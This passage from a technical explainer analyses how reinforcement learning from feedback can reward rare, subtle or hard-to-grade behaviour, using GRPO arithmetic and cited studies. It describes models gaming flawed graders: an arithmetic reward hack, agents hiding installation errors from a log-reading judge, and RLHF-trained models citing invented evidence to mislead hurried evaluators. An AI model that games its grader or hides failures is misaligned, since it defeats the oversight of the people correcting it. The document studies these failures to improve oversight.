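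Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed in the other two.

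By this measure, reward-seeking increased during o3's training, but these results do not establish why. It may have started out more common than some equally successful motive, or it may have earned more reward because the graders had flaws. Measuring how much reward each motive earned on the training tasks would help to distinguish these two explanations, but that requires a way to identify the motive behind each answer.

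The attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, which vigji made during an AI safety training course, found no such increase. vigji released the fine-tuned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model, whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's weights. That difference alone probably doesn't explain the null result, because they also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and measured large gaps. That model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after it was trained to exploit its tests. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or training tasks on which reward-seeking gained nothing. It may also have failed to recall the documents when it mattered, a problem that Højmark and colleagues met in some of their own tests.

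Another trait that the reward did not register did change in the Olmo 3 family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracked how often the models said they might be under evaluation. The rate was about 1% in pretraining. It rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell almost to zero with training on preference comparisons, and rose again with RLVR. Three more weeks of RLVR on the same data roughly doubled it. A program that checks a final answer gives no credit for these remarks, so their return must have had some other cause. They may have accompanied reasoning that led to correct answers, resembled that reasoning in the policy's features, or grown from a habit that supervised fine-tuning had already made common.

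## Rare behaviour

If a behaviour is rare in the comparison data, the reward model may never learn to detect it. Even a reward model that detects the behaviour perfectly may fail to change it, because each update depends on the answers the policy samples, and the behaviour may seldom appear in them. A behaviour too rare to appear in training can still occur every day in deployment, where the model gives far more answers.

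A large comparison dataset can still contain few examples of a rare behaviour. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 depends on whether an answer invents a legal citation. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons would contain about three examples. If each label is right 75% of the time, there is a 16% chance that at least two of the three mark the answer with the invented citation as better. Even if all three labels are right, a large network can memorise the pairs without learning the general rule. Collecting 100 examples by chance would take about a million comparisons. Writing them deliberately is much cheaper, but the developer has to know about the behaviour first.

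### How often training samples a rare answer

If a run samples 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, it produces 512 answers per step. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers then has about a 5% chance of appearing in any one step. Over 100 steps, the grader scores about five examples of it.

Those few examples can cause large updates. Suppose the behaviour appears once in a group of 16 and earns a reward of 1, while the other 15 answers earn 0. The mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so GRPO gives the rare answer an advantage of

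(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9.

Each of the others gets about −0.26. If the grader penalises the behaviour instead, the signs reverse. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward difference.

The division only partly compensates for rarity. In an extremely large group, it would make the average push on such a behaviour 100 times as strong, but in groups of 16 it makes the push only about four times as strong, because nearly all groups contain no example of the behaviour.

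The figure of 3.9 also assumes that the other 15 answers tie. Suppose instead that eight of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, but one of these shows the rare behaviour and loses 0.1 for it. Its advantage is then about 0.82, compared with 1.02 for the other correct answers, so the update still makes it more likely, though by less than the others. A penalty directly discourages a rare fault in a correct answer only if it is large enough to bring that answer's reward below the group's average.

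### Rare answers that deserve a reward

The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a task where a model must enter a secret sequence of colours. When the sequence was green-blue-red, the model already got it right 60% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When it was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. The grader could recognise both sequences equally well. An agent that kept a record of its failures could have ruled out combinations one by one, but GRPO samples each group without such a record.

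In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar limit for reasoning strategies: they did not see reinforcement learning produce a strategy that was missing from the earlier training. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random, then trained them with GRPO on longer puzzles. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only models and 50% for the backward-only ones. Models that had learned both strategies reached at least 95%, mainly by choosing the better strategy for each puzzle.

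*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses a simple agent, not a language model, that earns most of its reward by ending its path on a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target. Starting four target-widths away instead of three makes learning take more than ten times as long. Delaying the reward until the end of the path slows learning comparatively little. When the situations the agent faces vary widely, learning time grows polynomially with distance rather than exponentially.

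A rare correct answer can also lose probability while training succeeds overall. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, and 1% of all its answers use an unusual proof. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing a rare correct answer:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

Here N is the group size, μ the probability of a correct answer, and τ the probability of the rare one. The first term is the chance that the group lacks the rare answer. The other two terms remove groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since those groups produce no update.

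The table gives this probability for the unusual proof, alongside the results of training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes.

| Group size | Chance of an update without the unusual proof | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
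| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Before training, the model solved 10.9% of problems in one attempt and 70.5% within 256. Training with groups of eight therefore made it much more reliable but left it unable to solve some problems it could previously solve with enough attempts. Small groups often produce no update, and larger ones are more likely to include the rare answer, so the middle sizes do the most damage. The close match between the columns is partly coincidence, because the peak moves with μ and τ. Plyusov and colleagues also saw coverage fall in mazes with only one correct path, so losing alternative solutions cannot be the whole explanation.

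Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which most answers are already correct. With groups of eight, it raised the 256-attempt figure from 64.1% to 70.3% and slightly raised the single-attempt figure. *HPO* (2026) addresses a related imbalance. When successes are rare, most sampled answers fall below the group's average and produce negative updates. HPO reduces the weight of these updates and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

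### Mediocre answers that crowd out excellent ones

A common answer with a fairly good reward can hold back a rare answer with a better one. Shang and colleagues showed this with a policy that chooses among five answers. The best earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and the other three earn −1. In the hardest of their three settings, the policy initially chooses the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and the three bad ones a combined 45%.

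The best answer starts with a probability of 5% and a reward of 1, and the mediocre answer with a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.8. The remaining 45% is spread over answers scored −1. The average reward at the start is therefore 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so each answer's logit initially changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward. This rate is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. Because the mediocre answer gains so much faster, the best answer loses probability at first, and the policy settles on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the mediocre answer was also scored −1, the best answer became more likely from the beginning. The delay was shorter when the best answer started at 10% or 15%.

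An incorrect score can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that, if the best answer starts with a small enough probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), while training on the incorrect reward takes time at most proportional to p^(−1). The relative delay from using the true reward can therefore grow without limit as p shrinks, but it grows slowly. When p falls by a factor of 1,000, the ratio between the two bounds grows by a factor of only 1.7. The proof assumes that the answers share no features. If the policy represents the mediocre and best answers similarly, reinforcing one can also make the other more likely.

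A further experiment tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B with prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. Partial credit gives training something to reinforce sooner, but when one constraint was much easier, it could lead the policy to learn that one alone. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough fully correct answers.

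### When errors on improbable answers do not matter

Shang and colleagues also show that incorrect rewards for sufficiently rare answers have little effect. Their Proposition 2 compares a policy trained on a proxy reward with one trained on the true reward, starting from the same point. The two rewards differ only on a set of answers Z. The policies stay within ε of each other up to time T if the initial probability of Z is at most

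2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward and B is the length of the longest feature vector. "Within ε" means that the policies' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most ε.

The exponential weakens this guarantee quickly as T grows. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the answers in Z can have a combined probability of at most 1 in 7,400 at T = 0.5, about 1 in 1.1 million at T = 1, and about 1 in 24 billion at T = 2. In the toy experiments, T = 2 corresponds to only 20 updates.

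The bound is probably far too pessimistic for some policies. Suppose one answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and mistakenly earns a reward 1 higher than every other answer. If each answer has its own logit and many answers share the remaining probability, the favoured answer needs about 10,000 units of time to reach 50%, but the proposition guarantees that it stays harmless for only about half a unit. The proposition covers ordinary policy gradients, however, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, cuts the 10,000 units to about 200 in the limit of very large groups. Spillover from similar answers could shorten the time further.

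The result also applies when the true reward penalises a rare harmful behaviour and the proxy ignores it. While the bound holds, training on either reward gives almost the same policy. Adding an accurate penalty therefore has almost no effect on what the policy learns, even though the reward model can read the relevant feature. Unlike in the colour-sequence experiment, this does not depend on unlucky sampling, because the proof assumes exact gradients, which include every possible answer.

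### Hacks that training did not find

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how much reward hacking depends on what the policy already does. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and the grader was deliberately built to also accept the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never gave that wrong answer, so training could not reinforce it. The experimenter then printed the wrong answer in the prompt as the result of a previous attempt, added an example that copied such a hint, and made the expressions longer. Within about five training steps, the share of hacked answers rose from zero to 100% and true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

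A probe on the model's activations separated hacked from honest answers almost perfectly, but so did comparing the answer with the hint. Before the model began to write, the probe did little better than chance. A probe would be more useful for detecting a disguised hack, so the experimenter changed the grader to require at least four lines of working, though the grader did not check whether they were correct. The model could still have written plausible steps and then copied the hint, but it almost never did. The hack rate reached 6% once and fell back to zero, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

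This is only partly reassuring. Honest working and fake working earned the same reward, and training amplified honest working because it was far more common. On problems that the model could not solve honestly, a disguised hack would also have earned more reward than an honest attempt. The experiment used one very small model and a single run per setting. A more capable model might write convincing fake working often enough for training to reinforce it.

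### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Instead of waiting for a rare answer, a developer can reward the policy for variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a novelty bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer. They average the model's last-layer hidden states over an answer's tokens to get a vector h, and compute

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

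The sum runs over the answers in the group, and λ is a small constant. The bonus is low when many answers have similar vectors. For example, take a group of 16 answers whose vectors all have length 1, with λ = 0.1. If 15 of the vectors point the same way and the other is at right angles to them, each of the 15 similar answers gets a bonus of 1/15.1, or about 0.07, and the unusual answer gets 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

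On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO version did in 256. Given many attempts, the ordinary GRPO version also solved fewer problems than the untrained model, and the bonus largely prevented this loss.

Novelty is useful only if the representation captures meaningful differences between answers. In a separate test, Tuyls and colleagues used the same novelty measure to choose varied answers from a fixed pool. Strong models nearly always benefited, but weak ones, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained nothing or did worse. The measure also failed to help when the pool came from very random sampling, perhaps because incoherent answers look novel. In training, the bonus compares an answer only with others in the current batch, so an approach that failed many times in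 earlier batches can still count as new.

These experiments used graders that could check correctness. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without such a grader while limiting reward hacking. With a flawed grader, a policy that tries more unusual answers would probably also find the flaws sooner.

### Most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 answers. A grader catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

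Training on these flags can still reduce the behaviour. A harmful answer has a 90% chance of a penalty and a harmless one a 1% chance, so harmful answers receive less reward on average. If the false alarms are random, they mostly add noise.

If the grader's false alarms are not random, training also suppresses something harmless. Suppose 2% of answers mention medicines, the grader flags half of these, and all its false alarms fall among them. By the covariance formula, answers that mention medicines initially lose about 11 times as much total probability as the harmful ones. The harmful behaviour still shrinks faster relative to its own frequency, but most of the change in the policy is a side effect.

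A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If another grader with the same error rates must confirm each flag, 81 of the 100 harmful answers and only about ten harmless ones remain flagged, so 89% of the flags are correct. The improvement would be much smaller if the two graders were language models that misjudge the same kinds of answer.

### Rare in testing, frequent in deployment

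A behaviour that occurs in one answer in a million has about a 5% chance of appearing at all in the 51,200 answers of a 100-step run. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model answering a million queries a day would produce it about once a day on average. If a behaviour never appeared in those 51,200 answers, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 1 in 17,000, which allows up to 59 cases a day at a million daily queries.

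To see what ordinary tests miss, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat safety training). For each request, they compared the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most likely token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
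|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers, and with so many samples even a low rate of false alarms matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the Llama results, unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's style of answer.

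Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They shift the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, it counts as 1/1,000 of a case. Fifty such answers among 500 samples would give an estimate of 50 / 500 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The altered model could also supply harmful answers for training a reward model, although the paper uses it only for measurement.

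Harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so estimates for individual requests are not enough to predict how a model will behave with the public. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small evaluation to much larger numbers of queries. Its forecasts assume that the evaluation queries resemble those that users will send.

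### When training can ignore rare behaviour

Ignoring a rare behaviour is reasonable when each occurrence does little harm and nothing in training makes it more common. For example, if an odd phrase appears in one answer out of 10,000, trying to remove it could do more harm through false alarms than the phrase itself does.

Rare behaviour is less safe to ignore when it earns extra reward. The arithmetic hack was harmless while the model never sampled it, but took over in about five steps once the model did. A developer who checks for hacks only at the start of training would miss a hack like this. Longer runs, larger groups and novelty bonuses all give the model more chances to find a rare answer that earns a high reward.

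Rare behaviour is unsafe when a single occurrence can do serious harm, as when an agent deletes a company's records. Training on randomly sampled answers is a poor way to prevent such behaviour, even with a perfect grader. Developers can instead train on prompts that make the behaviour more likely, penalise a more common behaviour that the policy represents similarly, or block the action outside the model.

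A behaviour can be rare on average but common in particular circumstances. It may occur in 1 of 10,000 training answers because only 1 prompt in 10,000 triggers it, and the model then does it every time. A user whose work involves such prompts will often see the behaviour. If the developer can identify the trigger and add more prompts that contain it, the behaviour is easier to train away than one spread evenly across all prompts. But if all the model's answers to those prompts show the behaviour, there is no better answer to reinforce, and the developer first has to supply some.

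## Subtle and hard-to-grade behaviour

A fault such as an unjustified step in a proof or a security hole in a program can appear in every batch of training answers and still go unpenalised, because the people who compared the answers did not notice it. Sampling more answers helps with rare behaviour, but not with faults that these people overlook each time.

In RLHF, a judge's impression of an answer determines the label, the labels train the reward model, and the reward model's scores train the policy. If a sound answer and a faulty one leave the judge with the same impression, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. Collecting more of these labels adds no evidence about which answer is better, and a larger reward model or a longer training run cannot recover the difference from them.

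The reward model starts out as a language model, so it may still contain information that the judge lacks. If judges catch invented citations in familiar subjects, the reward model may learn to penalise them in unfamiliar subjects too. But if the dataset also includes comparisons from unfamiliar subjects, where the judges are guessing, those labels train the reward model to ignore invented citations there. Developers may therefore get better results by leaving out comparisons that the judges cannot assess.

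### Faults that raters notice some of the time

Most subtle faults are neither obvious nor invisible. Suppose two answers are the same except that one has a defect. A rater notices the defect with probability q and picks the sound answer, and otherwise guesses. The rater then picks the sound answer with probability

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the sound answer higher by

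ln[(1 + q) / (1 − q)].

This gap measures how well the reward model can detect the defect. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a sound answer against a defective one by e^gap, which equals (1 + q)/(1 − q). The last column of the table gives 4/q², the approximate number of comparisons needed to distinguish the raters' choices from pure guessing by the usual two-standard-error test.

| q | Raters pick the sound answer | Score gap | Change in odds at β = 1 | Comparisons needed |
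|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.02 | 1.02 times | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 times | 400 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.10 | 3 times | 16 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.94 | 19 times | 5 |

With enough data, a reward model can rank answers more accurately than the raters whose labels trained it. At q = 0.1, each rater is right only 55% of the time, but a reward model that has accurately learned the 0.20 reward gap ranks the sound answer first every time. Fine-tuning with a small β would then remove most of the defects from the policy's answers.

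Other features also affect the score. If raters' preference for a confident tone adds 0.4 to an answer's score, a confident wrong answer scores 0.20 higher than a hesitant right one when raters notice 10% of errors (q = 0.1). When they notice 90% (q = 0.9), the right answer scores 2.54 higher. The two answers tie when raters notice about 20% of errors.

Whether this makes the policy less accurate depends on which answers it already gives. Suppose that on hard questions 45% of its answers are confident and wrong, 45% are hesitant and right, 5% are confident and right, and 5% are hesitant and wrong. With q = 0.1, the share of right answers falls from 50% at the start to 47% at β = 1 and 41% at β = 0.25, then recovers to 49% at β = 0.1 and reaches 86% at β = 0.05. It recovers because confident right answers score highest and eventually make up most of the policy's output. A policy that could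 not write confident right answers would keep getting less accurate as β fell.

An average value of q can also be misleading. If raters notice half of all defects, they may have an even chance of catching each one, so that every defect lowers the reward by 1.10, or half of the defects may be obvious and the rest invisible. Say 80% of a policy's answers are sound, 10% have an obvious defect and 10% have an invisible one. Training removes the obvious defects but leaves the ratio of sound answers to invisibly defective ones at 8 to 1, so invisible defects rise from 10% of answers to 11%. The policy has improved, since 20% of its answers used to be defective, but raters now miss all of the remaining defects instead of half.

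### Judges who see only part of what happened

Sometimes a judge misses a fault because it is out of view. A coding agent may run dozens of commands while the user reads only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of this situation. Write s for everything that happened, G(s) for its true value and O(s) for the part that the judge sees. The judge forms a belief about what happened and compares two attempts by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited data it therefore learns, up to a constant,

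G_obs(s) = the average of G under the judge's belief after seeing O(s).

Two attempts that look the same have the same G_obs, however different they really were, and training favours the policy whose attempts look best.

An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no excess. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is larger than the reference policy's and it also looks better to the judge. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is smaller but its true value is lower, so that it loses too much true value in informing the judge. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

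They prove that at least one of these failures must occur, relative to the truly best policy, whenever the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy is not the best-looking. They assume that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. The proof is short. For any policy,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The best-looking policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best one. The left-hand side is therefore larger for the best-looking policy, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

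In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and the judge reads only the log. The agent can install it normally, skip it, or install it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge assigns equal probability to a hidden failure and a skipped installation, so it values the outcome at −3.

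| Action | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −3 |

Training on this judge's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. Normal installation would look better to the judge only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In simulations with other values, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the point they had calculated.

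A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem by giving an honest agent no credit. Some installers print nothing when they succeed, and the judge may take the lack of output as a sign that the agent skipped the task. The agent then learns to print needlessly long logs.

The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is depends on the judge having wrong expectations about the policy's behaviour. Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that, because such a judge would discount an empty log by the right amount. They call this case unrealistic. In ordinary RLHF, judges also label comparisons before the policy has finished changing, so even accurate expectations can go out of date.

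### Correcting for what the judge believed

If developers knew what a judge believed the AI had done, they could attribute the judge's label to that behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball. Some evaluators approved because they thought it was grasping the ball. Their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, but it gives no reason to think they value hovering.

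Lang and Forré describe each attempt by a list of features, and the judge's values by a weight for each feature. An attempt's true value is the weighted total of its true features, while the judge's feedback is the total, using the same weights, of the features the judge believes are there. Developers who know both sets of features can recover the true values from the feedback if every true feature list is some weighted sum of the lists the judge believed.

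One example uses code with four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A judge looks at four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one that is valid, so the judge believes none of them is vulnerable. The judge's feedback would be the same whether the judge dislikes vulnerabilities or likes them, so a learner could end up rewarding security holes.

One more block with the same features can fix this if the judge spots its vulnerability. Suppose the judge gives the first vulnerable block a score of 2, believing it is clean, and gives the new one −3. The judge believes the blocks differ only in vulnerability, so the weight on vulnerability must be −5, and the first block's true value is −3. A standard learner would treat the two scores as ratings of the same true features. Its best fit would give both blocks −0.5, which implies a weight of −2.5, half the correct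 penalty.

To make this correction, the learner has to know that the first block contains a vulnerability and that the judge missed it. Neither fact comes from the judge's labels, so the method does not overcome the limit on what labels can reveal. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply the missing information. They prove that an inexact model of the judge can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model could, and if it leaves no ambiguity about the true values. Their proposal is theoretical, and they do not test it on language models.

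The earlier paper includes a small test where the judge's beliefs were known exactly. Across four versions of its installation tasks, standard RLHF never found the truly best action, while a variant that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right answer. In the version where the variant failed, the judge could not tell whether the agent had suppressed errors during a successful installation, because the log was the same either way.

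### An experiment with hurried human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. They used two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In one, a model based on LLaMA-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems.

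For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest available tests.

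After PPO training was complete, 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. RLHF barely changed correctness in any of the three settings.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
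| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison uses the same questions. In the task-specific setting, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

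On the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with arguments containing subtle causal errors. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The reward largely explains the programming result. The two-test check had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. The check therefore approximated a hurried evaluator's judgment well, and a program that passed both tests but failed all the others earned full reward. Evaluators may also have approved more wrong programs because training had removed the obviously wrong ones, as in the example with obvious and invisible defects. Each question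 in the reading task had only one wrong choice, so the rise in false approvals there must have come from changes in the arguments.

These were small models, and three minutes is very little time when reading 5,000 tokens in full takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. In programming, Wen and colleagues also chose a weak check to imitate people, although the dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem. Their results show that training against hurried judgement can make that judgement less reliable, but not how often this happens with current models and graders.

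The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in November 2026. He wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is one user's impression and does not establish what caused the behaviour.

### Judging research proposals

Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' mistakes because the questions had known answers. The hardest tasks have no answer key, so the only available standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that uses this standard to test whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

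Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion.

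Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, so their choices carried little information about which proposal was better. If, as in the noticing example, two raters each recognise the better proposal with probability q and otherwise guess, they agree (1 + q²)/2 of the time. Agreement of 53% then corresponds to a q of about 0.25, and each researcher would pick the better proposal about 62% of the time. With 370 comparisons, 53% is also compatible with pure guessing. By the same formula, InstructGPT's labellers, who agreed about 73% of the time on everyday requests, would have a q of about 0.68.

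Discussion alone did not help, with overall agreement at 49% afterwards, but it did help when combined with a filter for strong confidence, which gave 68% agreement. From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. More careful reading could fix those. They attribute another 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Disagreements in that last group may have no single correct label for a reward model to learn.

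On the 92 filtered pairs, other researchers agreed with the labels about 77% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and narrowly.

The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, who discussed their labels with a colleague while the models worked alone. But the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

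The results on pairs of proposals written for the same question matter more for reinforcement learning. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs drawn from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

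Training compares answers to the same prompt, so these 18 pairs resemble the comparisons a grader would make during training. If the pattern held in a larger sample, training against such a grader would teach a policy to write proposals that answer the question more directly but that researchers like less. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but they are a reason to test a grader on answers to the same prompt before training with it.

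*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that, in blinded expert review, AI-written research proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This is consistent with the concern here, because graders can read presentation easily but have trouble predicting success, so they could have contributed to the difference. Good ideas may also be harder for the models to produce than good prose.

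### Is checking easier than producing?

A common reply to these worries is that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as the policy, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. If this holds generally, people could supervise models that are much better than them at the task.

The reply works well for the CUDA example. The judge is fooled only by relying on the log, and could check whether the software is installed by running a single command. Giving judges better access to the results would solve the problem even if they were no more skilled.

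The idea that checking work is easier than producing it holds less well for programs. One failing test shows that a program is wrong, but a program can pass its tests and still have faults. A judge who is shown an attack on a security hole can confirm it in seconds, yet finding the hole unaided may take more skill than writing the code did. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to find the faults themselves. In the reading task, the difficulty was time, because three minutes was too short to check the arguments against the passage.

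The reply fits research proposals worst. The real test of a proposal is to carry it out, which can take months, and until then a judge can only forecast the result. Some research results are quick to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) gives robustness to jailbreaks as an example and contrasts it with whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Even where checking starts out easy, training can make it harder. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators rejected 59% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 35% afterwards, on the same questions. A developer who estimated q from the starting policy's answers would have been too optimistic about q for the trained policy. Collecting new labels from the same evaluators would not reveal the drop, because they would approve the answers that fool them. Detecting it takes a more reliable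 check on at least a sample of answers, such as experts without a time limit or a much larger set of tests.

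## Removing an unwanted feature from the reward

Length is the best-known spurious feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful. Developers have since tried many corrections, some of which went too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model based on DeBERTa usually scored the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was of similar length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the incorrect answer above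 the wordy correct one.

Removing length from the reward is meant to stop length itself from affecting the reward. Answers can still get longer even if the removal is perfect. By the covariance rule, if a policy's longer answers are more often correct, rewarding correctness alone makes its answers longer.

### Subtracting a direction

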